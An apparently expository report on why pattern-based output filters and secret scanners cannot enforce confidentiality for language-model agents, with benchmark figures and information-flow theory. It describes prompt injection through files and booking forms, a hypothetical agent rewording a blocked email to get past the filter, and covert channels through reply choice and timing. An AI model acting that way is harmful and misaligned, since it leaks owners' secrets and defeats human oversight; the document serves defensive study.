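# Why pattern-based output filters cannot enforce confidentiality for language-model agents

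## What do output filters look for, and where do they sit in an agent?

An output filter is a program that inspects text leaving a computer system and stops, edits or reports anything that breaks a rule. Companies used such programs long before they used language models. The best-known kind is data-loss prevention (DLP) software, which applies rules to data leaving an organisation. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* places its heyday in the early 2000s, when sensitive data could leave an office only by a few routes, such as email and USB drives. Secret scanners are narrower and search text or code for credentials such as passwords and API keys, which programs use to prove their identity to other programs. Most of these tools are pattern-based, meaning they compare outgoing text with stored strings, formats or fingerprints of documents.

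Organisations now rely on the same filters to supervise agents. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, file access, code execution and web requests. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, describes the basic design as a loop in which the model reasons about a goal, chooses an action, observes the outcome, and repeats until it has finished the task. Each observation is added to the agent's context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces an output. A document that the agent opened ten steps ago can therefore affect the email it writes now, even if the email uses none of the document's wording.

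In this report, a secret is information that a given recipient is not authorised to learn, however it is worded. A recipient is anyone who can observe an agent's output, including the operator of a server the agent contacts. A leak is an output, or a series of outputs, from which an unauthorised recipient learns something about a secret. Pattern-based filters stop some leaks, and a firm may have good reason to run them, but a guarantee of confidentiality would have to hold for every output the agent could produce, in any wording.

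### Northgate's two secrets

Northgate, a fictional firm, gives an assistant agent access to its mail, its shared files, a web browser and a code editor. The agent can reach two secrets. One is a 256-bit API key, written as the prefix "ngk_" followed by 64 hexadecimal digits (each digit carries four bits). The other is a memo about a deal code-named Cormorant, in which Northgate will buy Halden AS, a Norwegian sensor maker with 310 staff, for $412 million and announce the purchase on 14 March. No outsider may learn either secret. Northgate's filter looks for text that matches the key's format, the code name or a fingerprint of the memo.

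### Where information leaves

Every place where the agent writes something that another party can observe is a way out.

| Channel | What Northgate's agent might put there | Who can observe it | Does a filter usually inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | An answer about the firm's plans | The person asking | Yes |
| Email | Body text, subject line, attachments | The addressee | Yes, where mail passes through DLP |
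| Search query | "takeover rules Norway sensor company" | The search company | Seldom |
| Tool argument | A notes field in a booking request | The operator of the booking service | Only with a filter in front of tool calls |
| Web address | Text appended to the address of a page | The operator of the server | Only with a network filter that reads whole addresses |
| File | A report in a shared folder | Everyone with access to the folder | Often, in storage that DLP covers |
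| Code | A script with the key pasted in | Readers of the code repository | Yes, where a secret scanner runs |
| Log | A record of each step the agent took | Administrators, outside vendors | Seldom |

Search queries and web addresses can send information out, which is easy to overlook because they look like ways of fetching it. The search company receives every word of the query, and when an agent opens a page, the server receives any text appended to the address, whether or not the page exists.

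The last column reflects where firms install these tools. Microsoft's DLP product, Purview, can apply document fingerprints in Microsoft's mail, file-storage and chat services and on employees' devices, according to Microsoft's *Document fingerprinting*. Secret scanners typically run when a programmer saves a change to a code repository. Filters made for language models mostly check the final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that a firm could enforce privacy there as long as the model only answered questions, but that this is not enough for an agent, because sensitive text also passes through queries, tool arguments and stored notes before any answer exists.

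The number of such routes grows with the number of tools. *AgentRaft* (2026), a paper on agents that send more data than a task needs, divides tool functions into sources, which return a user's information, and sinks, which transmit data to third parties. Of the 6,675 tools it counted in one public marketplace, 58.5% were for data management and analysis and 39.8% were for enterprise collaboration (some tools were in several categories). An agent with tools from both categories can read a spreadsheet and post its contents elsewhere in a single task.

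When several agents share a task, they can also leak data through their messages to one another and their shared memory. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found that filters rarely cover these channels. In one example, a healthcare scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent. The paper's benchmark gives agents access to sensitive fields (29 in the median scenario), of which the task requires about three, and records where the others appear. Across 4,979 runs with five models released in 2024, groups of agents put at least one unneeded field into the final output in 27.2% of runs and into messages between agents in 68.8%. Counting shared memory as well, 68.9% of runs exposed at least one unneeded field, so an audit of final outputs alone would have wrongly passed 41.7% of all runs.

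Those figures measure how much sensitive material passes through channels that filters do not check, not how much reaches an outsider. El Yagoubi and colleagues score agents on data minimisation, the principle that even trusted parts of a system should receive only what they need, and they distinguish this from confidentiality against outsiders. A message between two of Northgate's own agents is a leak only if someone unauthorised can read it, such as a vendor who stores the logs.

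### The matching methods

The simplest method is a keyword list. Northgate's filter fires when outgoing text contains "Cormorant". Such a filter finds only the words an administrator has entered. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), a study of private-data leaks from agents, reproduces the default settings of LLM Guard, ProtectAI's set of scanners for language-model text. The default banned strings are "test", "hello", "world", "private" and "secret", which are plainly placeholders. A variant looks for the label next to a secret instead of the secret itself. The open-source scanner *detect-secrets* flags values assigned to variables with names such as "password", so it finds weak passwords that look like ordinary words. Its documentation also gives an example it misses, the password "hunter2" assigned to a variable called "login".

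A regular expression describes a format instead of a fixed string. Northgate's rule for its key, ngk_[0-9a-f]{64}, matches the prefix followed by exactly 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. It matches every key the firm issues in that format without the filter storing any of them. Formats that also occur in innocent text need supporting evidence. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* gives a rule for the Argentine national identity number that requires eight digits separated by periods, as in 12.345.678, and a related keyword within 250 characters. The punctuation must match the rule exactly. Microsoft describes a fictional bank whose staff write card numbers with slashes, as in 4111/1111/1111/1111. The built-in rule does not detect these numbers, so the bank's administrators have to add their own pattern.

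Checksums remove most accidental matches. Microsoft's *Credit card number* defines the target as 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn test, a checksum that card issuers build into the number. The test doubles every second digit, starting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111 the total is 30, so the number passes. Changing the final 1 to a 2 makes the total 31, so the number fails. One in ten random digit strings passes, so the test discards about nine in ten of the order numbers and tracking codes of the right length.

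Many credentials have no fixed format, but a scanner can test whether a string looks random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the string. A string of eight identical letters scores 0 bits per character, "password" scores 2.75, and 64 random hexadecimal digits score about 3.8, close to the maximum of 4 for an alphabet of 16 symbols. By default, *detect-secrets* flags hexadecimal strings above 3.0 and strings in base64, an alphabet of 64 symbols, above 4.5. Lower limits find more secrets but raise more false alarms, according to the tool's configuration notes. Because the formula measures only the mix of characters, "0123456789abcdef" scores the maximum of 4, and the harmless identification code of a software release may too.

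Scanners often combine these tests. The University of Cambridge's *How to add custom secret detection rules* gives an example rule for the scanner Gitleaks that uses a keyword, a minimum entropy of 4, and a regular expression for the setting SECRET_KEY followed by up to 50 permitted characters. The guide recommends making rules as specific as possible, because a broad rule would cause problems for every project in the university that uses the scanner.

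Exact matching, the most specific method, compares text with a table of known values. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes a version for tables of up to 100 million rows. A firm using it computes a hash of each value, a scrambled form that nobody can practically reverse, and uploads only the hashes. When an email contains a number in the format of a US social security number, the software hashes it and checks whether the result is in the table. It then looks nearby for other values from the same row. In Microsoft's example, the number 987-65-4320 appears with the name Isaiah Langer and his date of birth. A number in the right format that belongs to nobody in the table does not trigger a match. Northgate could treat its API key in the same way, and its filter would then flag only that key.

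A filter that protects documents needs to recognise parts of them, which it can do with fingerprints. A fingerprint is a set of short hashes computed from a document, often from overlapping word sequences. Suppose the memo contains the sentence "Northgate will buy Halden AS for $412 million". This sentence has five overlapping four-word sequences, from "Northgate will buy Halden" and "will buy Halden AS" to "AS for $412 million". The filter stores a hash of each. It splits every outgoing message in the same way and counts the matching hashes, so it can detect the sentence even when someone copies it into a long email.

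Keeping every hash takes space, so *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) keeps only a sample. Its algorithm slides a window along the series of hashes and keeps the smallest hash in each window. If two documents share a verbatim passage long enough to fill a window, the algorithm picks the same hash from both, so it is guaranteed to detect the copy. With runs of four words and a window of five hashes, that length is 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 words, the length of Northgate's sentence. (The original works on characters instead of words.)

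Commercial fingerprints can be coarser. Microsoft designed its own for standard forms. If a firm uploads a blank patent form, for example, Purview recognises filled-in copies by their shared wording. The administrator chooses how much of the text must match, from 30% to 90%, or requires an exact match, which misses copies with even the smallest change. The feature does not work on password-protected files, files that contain only images, or files above 4 MB.

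### Block, redact or alert

After a match, the filter can block the output, redact it by removing or masking the matching part, or let it through and alert someone. Microsoft's *Create a custom sensitive information type using PowerShell* suggests blocking on high-confidence matches and sending a notification on low-confidence ones. Redaction works better for the API key than for the memo. The filter can mask the key without spoiling the rest of the message, but masking "Cormorant" leaves the buyer, the target and the price in place.

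Many firms seem to learn of a match only after the data has left. A Cloud Security Alliance survey of more than 433 IT professionals, reported by IT Brew, found that DLP blocked only 16% of reported detections before the data left. The alliance ran the survey with Jazz, which sells a newer kind of DLP. The low figure may reflect cautious settings as much as poor matching, since a firm that fears interrupting its staff will choose alerts over blocking. An alert is still useful when the firm can cancel a leaked key, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a fact such as the price of Halden AS.

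Some responses are also designed for a human sender. Microsoft's product can show the sender a notice asking them to check that the recipients are entitled to the document, and can let the sender override a warning by giving a business reason. When the sender is an agent, the firm has to decide who receives the notice. If the agent receives it as an error message, the notice enters its context, and the agent may reword the message and try again.

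### What Northgate's filter catches and what it passes

Suppose the agent writes to an outside law firm: "Background on Cormorant: Northgate will buy Halden AS for $412 million." The code name matches the keyword rule, and the eight words from the memo match the fingerprint. The filter blocks the email, as Northgate intended.

Now the agent books a room at a hotel and explains the date: "We need the press room in mid-March because we are taking over a Norwegian sensor manufacturer, about 300 people, for a little over $400 million." The message contains no key, no code name and no run of four words from the memo, so the filter passes it. The hotel's events manager now knows the buyer, the approximate price and the month, and could probably narrow down the target with a list of Norwegian companies. Adding "Halden" to the keyword list would not have helped, because the message does not contain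 the name. (The word would also have blocked harmless messages about the Norwegian town of Halden.)

### Error, injection and persistence

The hotel email could have come about in three different ways, and a filter faces a different problem in each.

A leak may be an ordinary error. In an example from *AgentRaft*, a user asks an agent to email the total cost of an order to a tax address, and the agent writes the total in the body but also attaches the full invoice. *ToolMinimize* (2026), which describes a program that strips unnecessary personal data from tool calls, gives subtler cases in which emails mention a "recent job loss" that the task did not require. The program's basic version decides field by field what a tool needs. Because an email needs a body, that version left the whole body unchanged, and the program needed an extension to examine the text inside it. Half of the scenarios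 in *AgentLeak* also contain no attacker, and El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute such leaks to misconfiguration, default settings and models that are too helpful. Pattern matching is most likely to catch errors like the attached invoice, where the agent copies a whole document. It has much less to match in a passing remark about someone's job.

An attacker may also cause the disclosure through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows them. The material may be a web page, a retrieved document or a tool's response. Lahjouji and Colaco note that an attacker can also get such instructions into an agent's memory, where they remain for a later session. In *You Told Me to Do It* the instructions were in README files, the documents that introduce a software project, and LLM Guard's scanners for regular expressions and for credentials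 detected none of them. An instruction to send a file somewhere need not contain a credential, so a firm cannot count on its credential scanner to catch the attack in the agent's input. Output filters are also at a disadvantage, because the attacker can choose both the channel and the wording of the disclosure after a firm like Northgate has fixed its rules. For example, a hotel's booking form might tell any assistant that fills it in to describe upcoming company news in general terms, without names or exact figures.

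Finally, the agent may work around a restriction to complete its task. For example, the filter might block its first email to the hotel for mentioning Cormorant. The agent still has to book a room, so it removes the code name and sends the version above. It reworded the email in response to the block, so the leak is neither an attack nor an accident. There is less evidence for this route than for the other two. El Yagoubi and colleagues remark that agents often disregard privacy instructions in their prompts when they coordinate with one another, but ignoring an instruction is easier than getting round a filter. At Northgate, a filter that inspects each email separately would pass the second one. The only trace would be the earlier block in an alert log, which someone would have to read before the hotel acted on the information.

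## How reliably do filters catch the strings they were built for?

Pattern matching is most likely to work when a secret has a fixed format and the agent copies it exactly, as when Northgate's agent pastes the API key into an email. A filter's recall is the share of real secrets that raise an alert, and its precision is the share of alerts that are correct. A filter that flagged every message would have perfect recall but very low precision. Secret scanners offer the clearest evidence because researchers can run them on public code, although code differs somewhat from an agent's emails.

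### Nine scanners in 2023, six in 2025

Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, ran five open-source and four proprietary tools on a benchmark of 818 public GitHub repositories. The benchmark's creators had extracted 97,479 strings that looked like credentials and checked them by hand, and 15,084 were real secrets. GitHub's own scanner had the best precision, 75%, but found only 36% of the secrets. Gitleaks had the best recall, 88%, and 46% of its alerts were correct. Five of the nine tools had a precision below 7%, and one of them, SpectralOps, raised more than 1.5 million alerts. (The true precision may be a little better, because the study counted every alert outside the benchmark as false.)

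In those recall figures, a secret counts as found if the tool reported it anywhere in the repository. The same key often appears in several files and in their old versions, and a firm that wants to remove it needs every location. When Basak and colleagues required the exact location, Gitleaks still reached 86% recall, but GitHub's scanner dropped to 3%.

The benchmark also favoured Gitleaks and TruffleHog because its creators had used them to find candidate secrets, a bias that Basak and colleagues acknowledge. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this bias in their 2025 paper, *Hey, Your Secrets Leaked! Detecting and Characterizing Secret Leakage in the Wild*. They sampled 1.8 million files from GitHub, PyPI (the public index of Python packages) and small apps that run inside the Chinese messaging service WeChat. They ran six tools over the files, and two experts judged the flagged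 strings without knowing which tool had flagged them. This process identified 11,826 real secrets. The table compares five tools that both teams tested. Recall counts each distinct secret once per project.

| Tool | Precision, 2023 | Recall, 2023 | Precision, 2025 | Recall, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% | 27% | 65% |
| ggshield | 19% | 46% | 73% | 19% |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% | 2% | 13% |
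| Whispers | 1% | 38% | 4% | 14% |
| Repo-supervisor | 2% | 17% | 0.1% | 5% |

All five tools found a smaller share of the secrets in the newer benchmark. Even these figures probably overstate the share they catch, because the benchmark excludes any secret that none of the six tools flagged. Zhou and colleagues' own scanner, KeySentinel, did much better. It combines 910 regular expressions with several filters, including a small neural network that recognises passwords, and it reached 91% precision and 82% recall across all occurrences. This is a strong result, but KeySentinel's developers built the benchmark, and the scanner still missed nearly one secret in five.

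Such averages mix easy formats with hard ones. About 60% of the secrets Zhou and colleagues detected were passwords and other strings with no distinctive structure. In the 2023 benchmark, Gitleaks found 99% of distinct private keys, which normally come with a standard header line, compared with 75% of API keys and 56% of authentication tokens.

### Why a literal secret gets through

Basak and colleagues examined a sample of 50 misses from each tool. Some tools had no rule for the credential. TruffleHog, for instance, had none for the keys of IGDB, a video-game database, and nobody had updated the rules of Whispers since August 2021. Other tools skipped whole file types. To avoid false alarms, ggshield did not scan HTML files, although HTML was among the five file types with the most secrets in the benchmark. Some rules also contained mistakes. One in Whispers required the word "key" or "token"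 at the end of a string, so it missed a setting that began with "api_key=".

A rule can describe a credential's format correctly and still fail because of the character next to the credential. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) tested three scanners, including Mishra's own, on credentials generated from scanners' regular expressions, so each exactly matched the format its rule described. The credentials were placed in different surroundings, such as a quoted setting or a function call. Mishra's scanner detected at least 99.76% of them in ten kinds of surroundings, but only 52.33% when the credential ended in a hyphen. The cause was \b, a regular-expression instruction that matches only at a boundary between a letter, digit or underscore and some other character. A hyphen followed by a quotation mark forms no such boundary, so two rules with a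 fixed credential length missed the credential every time, and three with a variable length matched a shortened version of it.

Few real credentials would trigger this particular fault. Mishra calculates that one common token format can never be affected and that another fails once in 64 cases. A defect in Gitleaks was broader. The program accepts only certain characters directly after a credential, and this affected six of the nine credential types it could otherwise detect. TruffleHog had no weakness of this kind but covered the fewest types. (Mishra declines to rank the three, because ten shared credential types are too few to show a significant difference in recall.)

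Detection was deterministic within each credential type, so if a faulty rule misses a key once, it will miss that key every time it appears in the same surroundings. A recall of 88% therefore does not mean that each secret has an 88% chance of being caught. Suppose Northgate's filter recognised a key only when a space or a quotation mark followed it. The filter would then miss the key whenever the agent put it directly before a full stop. Agents write prose, code and web addresses, so a key can appear in many more surroundings than the one or two that the rule's author is likely to have tested.

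### Why harmless text raises alerts

Most of the false alarms that Basak and colleagues examined came from broad rules. Whispers flagged placeholders such as "testkey" because they ended in "key". A password rule matched "pwd", which is also a Unix command. TruffleHog treated part of a web address, "add-a-file-using-the-", as a GitLab token because it had a permitted length and appeared near the word "gitlab". Entropy did not separate readable strings from random-looking ones well either. "ThisIsAReallyLongString" scored 4.11 bits per character, slightly more than a random-looking string at 4.08. More recently, *Argus* (2025) reported that Gitleaks raised 635 false alarms on ten popular repositories and TruffleHog raised 370. Whispers raised only 131, mainly because it looked at fewer kinds of file.

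Some tools check a suspected credential by trying it out. TruffleHog sends a harmless request to Amazon's cloud service with a suspected Amazon key and reports the key only if the service accepts it. With these checks on, TruffleHog's alerts in the 2023 study fell from about 91,000 to 611, and its precision rose from 6% to 90%. However, it does not report a working key if the service is unreachable during the check. The method also needs a service that can confirm the secret, which exists for an API key but not for the price of Halden AS.

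### The base rate

Even a low rate of false alarms produces mostly false alerts when secrets are rare. Let b be the share of messages that contain a secret, r the recall, and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless messages that the filter flags. Then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose one message in 10,000 contains a literal secret, and the filter has Gitleaks's 88% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Out of a million messages, 100 contain a secret. The filter flags 88 of them and lets the other 12 through without an alert. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless messages, or about 5,000. Only 1.7% of the roughly 5,088 alerts are therefore correct. If each alert takes three minutes to review, staff spend about 250 hours finding the 88 secrets.

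Better recall barely improves precision. A filter that caught all 100 secrets would still have a precision of only 2%. For half of its alerts to be correct, a filter with 88% recall could flag at most about one in 11,000 harmless messages.

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark shows a similar pattern in real files. Gitleaks's precision was 61% on files from GitHub (one secret per 80 files), 17% on files from PyPI (one per 202) and 9% on files from WeChat (one per 547). Scarcity does not explain the whole drop, since secrets were about seven times rarer on WeChat than on GitHub, while the ratio of correct to false alerts fell about sixteenfold. The WeChat files may also have contained more text that resembles a credential.

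Northgate's rule for its own key mostly avoids this problem, because almost no innocent message contains a string in that format. The problem affects rules that have to be broad, such as a test for random-looking strings or a search for anything labelled as a password. It would also affect the keyword "Cormorant" if a few of Northgate's staff wrote to each other about birdwatching.

### From blocking to alerting

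In the example above, a filter set to block would stop about 57 harmless messages for every real secret. Few businesses would put up with that for long. Operators can narrow the rules, which reduces false alarms but lets more secrets through. In the 2025 results, for example, nearly three in four of ggshield's alerts were correct, but it missed about four in five distinct secrets, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its strict regular expressions. Alternatively, operators can set the filter to alert instead of block.

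A data security guide from the vendor Palo Alto Networks advises that alerts and notifications are usually better than blocking users, because blocking hurts productivity and frustrates people who don't understand the reason for it. But alerts only help if somebody reads them. In TechTarget's *DLP in the GenAI Era*, most of the 370 respondents said false alarms drained their security team's time. Basak and colleagues cite an older warning from the security researchers Brian Chess and Gary McGraw that a high rate of false alarms can lead people to stop using a tool and so miss everything.

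In the Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (October 2026), 16% of respondents who had had a data loss reported that DLP blocked their most significant incident before the data left. IT Brew's account of the survey describes the 16% more broadly, and adds that organisations caught just over a third of incidents after the data had gone. Jazz, the DLP vendor that sponsored the survey, advertises its product as a replacement for rule-based filtering, so it has an interest in a low blocking figure.

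The 16% comes from a question about each respondent's worst incident, so it is not a recall rate. The answers will seldom include the stray card numbers that a filter stops every day. The figure does suggest that firms usually cannot count on DLP to stop a serious loss in time.

### The case for keeping them

Pattern filters can still be worth using despite these limits. Several, including Gitleaks and TruffleHog, are open source, and they need little computing power compared with a language model. KeySentinel took 0.36 seconds per file on average, while the OpenAI models GPT-4 Turbo and o1-preview took 7.57 and 19.61 seconds. Those models date from 2024 and newer ones may be faster, but a firm that inspects every message its agents send will notice a difference this large.

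An auditor can also find out exactly why a pattern filter failed. Mishra traced the hyphen fault to a specific part of five regular expressions, corrected them, and confirmed with the same tests that they now worked without new false alarms on real code. By rerunning the tests, Mishra also found that an earlier correction, which had looked sensible, broke two of the rules completely. An auditor can read a rule, test it, and find out what it would have done with last month's email. Filters that use a trained model to judge meaning are harder to check in this way, however accurate they are.

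People and programs disclose literal secrets by accident. Zhou and colleagues scanned seven internal code repositories at an IT company whose rules forbade credentials in code. All seven contained some, and the repositories' owners confirmed that 38 of the 104 they checked were valid. Employees are also careless with chatbots. Infosecurity Magazine's *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* reports that the security company Zscaler recorded over 410 million violations of DLP rules involving ChatGPT in 2025, typically by staff who meant no harm. An unknown share of these rule matches must have been false alarms, but even a small fraction would involve a lot of real data.

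Agents add to this traffic. Netskope, another security company, counts how often an AI service returns information that the user or agent was not authorised to see. According to Express Computer's *Downstream AI data violations more than double*, the average organisation went from 12 such cases a week to 31 within a year. Andrew Bales, an analyst at Gartner, considers traditional DLP outmatched by agents, but he told IT Brew that it will have a place as long as people share data they shouldn't.

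Blocking is the sensible setting for Northgate's API key. The rule will hardly ever stop a harmless message, and an alert might arrive too late. Basak and colleagues cite research in which attackers started using leaked keys within a minute.

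## What would a guarantee of confidentiality require?

Nobody can list in advance every output from which a recipient could learn Northgate's key or its deal. Computer scientists therefore define a secret as confidential if the recipient would have observed the same things had the secret been different. This definition does not depend on how outputs are worded.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives the standard definition. It applies to a machine shared by many users, some of whom handle secrets. The users with secrets are noninterfering with everyone else if nothing they do changes what everyone else sees. In symbols, let w be the sequence of commands that all users have entered, purge(w) the same sequence without the commands of the users with secrets, and view(w) what an ordinary user sees after w. Noninterference requires view(w)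 = view(purge(w)) for every w.

The term "purge" comes from Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992). Rushby explains that noninterference was an advance because it describes the result a mechanism must achieve and leaves the choice of mechanism open. Earlier definitions described a mechanism for controlling access, and an obviously insecure system could fully satisfy them.

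An agent's secret is usually a document, not a series of commands, so a later version of the definition fits better. Le Guernic, Banerjee and colleagues, in *Automata-based Confidentiality Monitoring*, compare two runs of a program that have the same public inputs but different secrets. The program is noninterfering if the public outputs always match. An agent chooses its words partly at random, so its outputs can differ between runs even when the secret stays the same. The comparison therefore has to be between probabilities. Let S be the secret, X everything else that goes into the agent, and O everything the recipient can observe. The agent is noninterfering if

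P(O = o | S = s₁, X = x) = P(O = o | S = s₂, X = x)

for every output o, every pair of possible secrets s₁ and s₂, and every public input x.

Checking that the same outputs are possible for every possible secret would not be enough. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, but if the system picks each of its three options equally often, its output matches the secret bit two times in three.

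Suppose two versions of Northgate's memo differ only in the announcement date, 14 March in one and 14 February in the other. If someone asks about the firm's opening hours, the agent should give the same replies equally often with either memo. The email to the hotel fails the test because "mid-March" would have become "mid-February".

Less obvious differences, such as how often the agent declines to answer, can also leak the secret. Suppose a journalist asks about acquisitions, and the agent sometimes declines to comment and otherwise answers "No". It declines in 60% of runs with the March memo and in 90% with the February memo. Neither reply mentions a date, but a journalist who knows these rates and initially considers the two dates equally likely should put the chance of March at 80% after hearing "No".

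### Two agents with the same answer

Suppose that in January the journalist asks whether Northgate will announce an acquisition in February. A fixed agent says "No" to every question about acquisitions and never opens the memo. A reading agent looks up the date in the memo and answers truthfully. The real memo gives 14 March, so both agents answer "No".

The fixed agent would also have said "No" with the February memo, so its answer carries no information about the date. The reading agent would have said "Yes", so a journalist who knows how it works can rule out February. An output filter receives the same "No" in both cases, so it either lets the reading agent's leak through or blocks a harmless answer from the fixed agent. This is true of any filter that sees only the text, whether it is a regular expression, a language model or a person who reads every message.

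Even with a copy of the memo, the filter could not tell the agents apart. It could work out that "No" is the correct answer, but the fixed agent also gives that answer, by luck. Distinguishing the agents requires knowing what each would have said if the memo had been different.

If the journalist doesn't know which agent she is dealing with, she learns less, but she still learns something. If she considers the two agents equally likely and puts the chance of a February announcement at 50%, a "No" lowers her estimate to 33%. She can also find out more about the agent by asking it questions she already knows the answers to.

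Le Guernic and colleagues make the same argument with two short programs. Each has a secret bit h and a visible number x, which starts at 0. The first program sets x to 1 if h is true and otherwise does nothing, while the second always does nothing. When h is false, the two programs behave identically, but only the first reveals that h is false, because it would have changed x if h were true. They quote the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who observed that the information in a message depends on the set of messages it comes from.

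### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it just before a violation. Firewalls and most of the operating-system protections known at the time work this way. Because the monitor observes only the current run, it must be able to judge that run on its own. It also cannot wait for later steps to correct a violation, since the program might end at any moment. Finally, every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and each one says that some particular bad thing never happens.

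Access control is a safety property because the forbidden operation appears in the run itself. Information flow is not a safety property, because whether the reading agent's "No" is a leak depends on what the agent would have said with the February memo, in a run that never took place. Schneider concludes that no monitor of this kind can exactly enforce the absence of information flow.

An output filter observes even less than Schneider's monitors, since it receives the outgoing text but not the agent's other steps. Schneider's result also applies to redaction, because he considers replacing a forbidden step with a permitted one to be essentially the same as stopping the program.

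A monitor can, however, enforce a stricter policy that prevents leaks but also blocks many harmless actions. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send any message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read one. This rule would stop Northgate's agent from emailing the memo's contents to anyone, but also from emailing the hotel about anything once it had opened a file. The rule works because it depends on whether the agent has read a file, regardless of how the message is worded.

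Clarkson and Schneider later used the term "hyperproperties" for policies that cannot be judged from a single run. A hyperproperty is a condition on the set of all runs a system can produce. One of their examples is a one-second limit on a service's average response time over all its runs. A single response time does not show whether the service meets that limit.

Noninterference is also a hyperproperty. One version, for systems that make random choices, requires that for any two possible runs there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. The reading agent fails this test because it has a possible run with the March memo and a possible run in which the journalist receives "Yes", but no run with both. Clarkson and Schneider found that every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty. They do not claim that all such policies are,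 because researchers have no agreed definition of an information-flow policy.

An auditor who wants to test for leaks therefore has to compare runs. Northgate could give its agent the March memo and the February memo in turn, ask the same questions, and look for differences in the replies. This would expose the reading agent immediately. Small differences take many more runs to find. If the agent gives a certain reply in 50% of runs with one memo and 51% with the other, the auditor needs nearly 40,000 runs with each memo to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the result covers only those questions and those two memos.

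A monitor can do better if it has access to the program as well as the run. Le Guernic and colleagues designed one for a small programming language and proved that it enforces noninterference, leaving aside timing and programs that never finish. The monitor tracks which variables' values might depend on the secret, and it accounts for commands that the program skipped. If an output's value might depend on the secret, the monitor replaces it with a default message. If the secret might have determined whether the program reached the output command, the monitor suppresses the output.

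This method needs a program whose steps show which values depend on which. A language model computes each word from everything in its context, and nobody can reliably trace which parts made a difference. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore cautiously assumes that a model's response may depend on all of its input. Under that assumption, everything Northgate's agent writes after reading the memo counts as confidential, including a reply about opening hours.

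### A filter that does limit leaks

An output filter that permits only messages from a fixed list does provide a guarantee, although it cannot recognise secrets any better than other filters. If the list has N messages, each message can carry at most log₂ N bits about a secret, because the recipient can receive only N different messages.

Suppose Northgate lets its agent send the hotel any of sixteen prepared replies, such as "Please confirm the booking" and "Please cancel". Each reply can carry at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, which is one hexadecimal digit of the API key. An attacker who controlled the agent could assign a digit to each reply, but would need 64 messages to obtain the whole key. If Northgate allowed only ten messages, the attacker would get at most 40 of the 256 bits. The remaining 216 bits would leave far too many possibilities to try.

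Free text has a much higher limit. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token can carry log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. At that rate, the API key fits into 17 tokens, and a reply of 200 tokens can carry about 3,100 bits.

| What the agent may send | Different outputs | Maximum information | Messages needed for the key |
|---|---|---|---|
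| One fixed message at a fixed time | 1 | 0 bits | No number is enough |
| "Yes" or "No" | 2 | 1 bit | 256 |
| One of 16 replies | 16 | 4 bits | 64 |
| One of 16 replies, or nothing | 17 | 4.1 bits | 63 |
| One of 16 replies, in any minute of an hour | 960 | 9.9 bits | 26 |
| 17 tokens of free text | 50,000¹⁷ | 265 bits | 1 |
| 200 tokens of free text | 50,000²⁰⁰ | 3,122 bits | 1 |

The figures for free text are upper limits that assume the agent may send any string of tokens, including gibberish. Readable prose carries less, but if the agent had just two acceptable choices for each token, 200 tokens could still carry 200 bits, which is most of the key.

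A filter that lists forbidden text hardly changes these limits. Blocking half of all possible 200-token messages would lower the maximum by one bit, from 3,122 to 3,121, and blocking 99.9% of them would lower it by about ten bits. To lower it to four bits, the filter would have to block all but sixteen messages. Northgate's pattern rules can still catch a key pasted by mistake, but they put no useful limit on what the agent could send.

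The table also shows why silence and timing matter. If the hotel expects a message and none arrives, it can learn something from the absence. Le Guernic and colleagues suppress some outputs for this reason, even when the text would be the same whatever the secret was. Letting the agent choose the minute in which it sends a reply more than doubles the number of bits it can convey. Northgate could close both channels by sending exactly one message at a set time each day, with a default message when there is nothing to report. Few systems go this far. Costa and colleagues, for example, leave timing and the length of network packets outside their security model.

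Developers can apply the same principle to the types of data an agent may return. Costa and colleagues rank these types by how much information they can hold. A yes-or-no value ranks lowest, then a choice from a fixed list, then free text, which has no fixed limit.

Such a limit does not measure how much harm each bit does. Four bits of the API key are useless to an attacker, but the journalist can learn from a single bit whether the announcement will be in February.

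### Two upper limits on a leak

Mutual information measures how much an output reveals about a secret on average. Its formula is

I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O).

Here H(S) is the recipient's uncertainty about the secret before the output arrives, and H(S | O) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits. H is the entropy formula that secret scanners use, applied to the probabilities of the possible secrets instead of character frequencies.

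If the journalist considers February and March equally likely, she starts with one bit of uncertainty. The reading agent's answer removes that bit, while the fixed agent's answer removes none of it. The agent that declined to comment at different rates reveals about 0.09 bits per answer. Under noninterference, the mutual information between the secret and the answer is zero for every public input, whatever the recipient believed beforehand.

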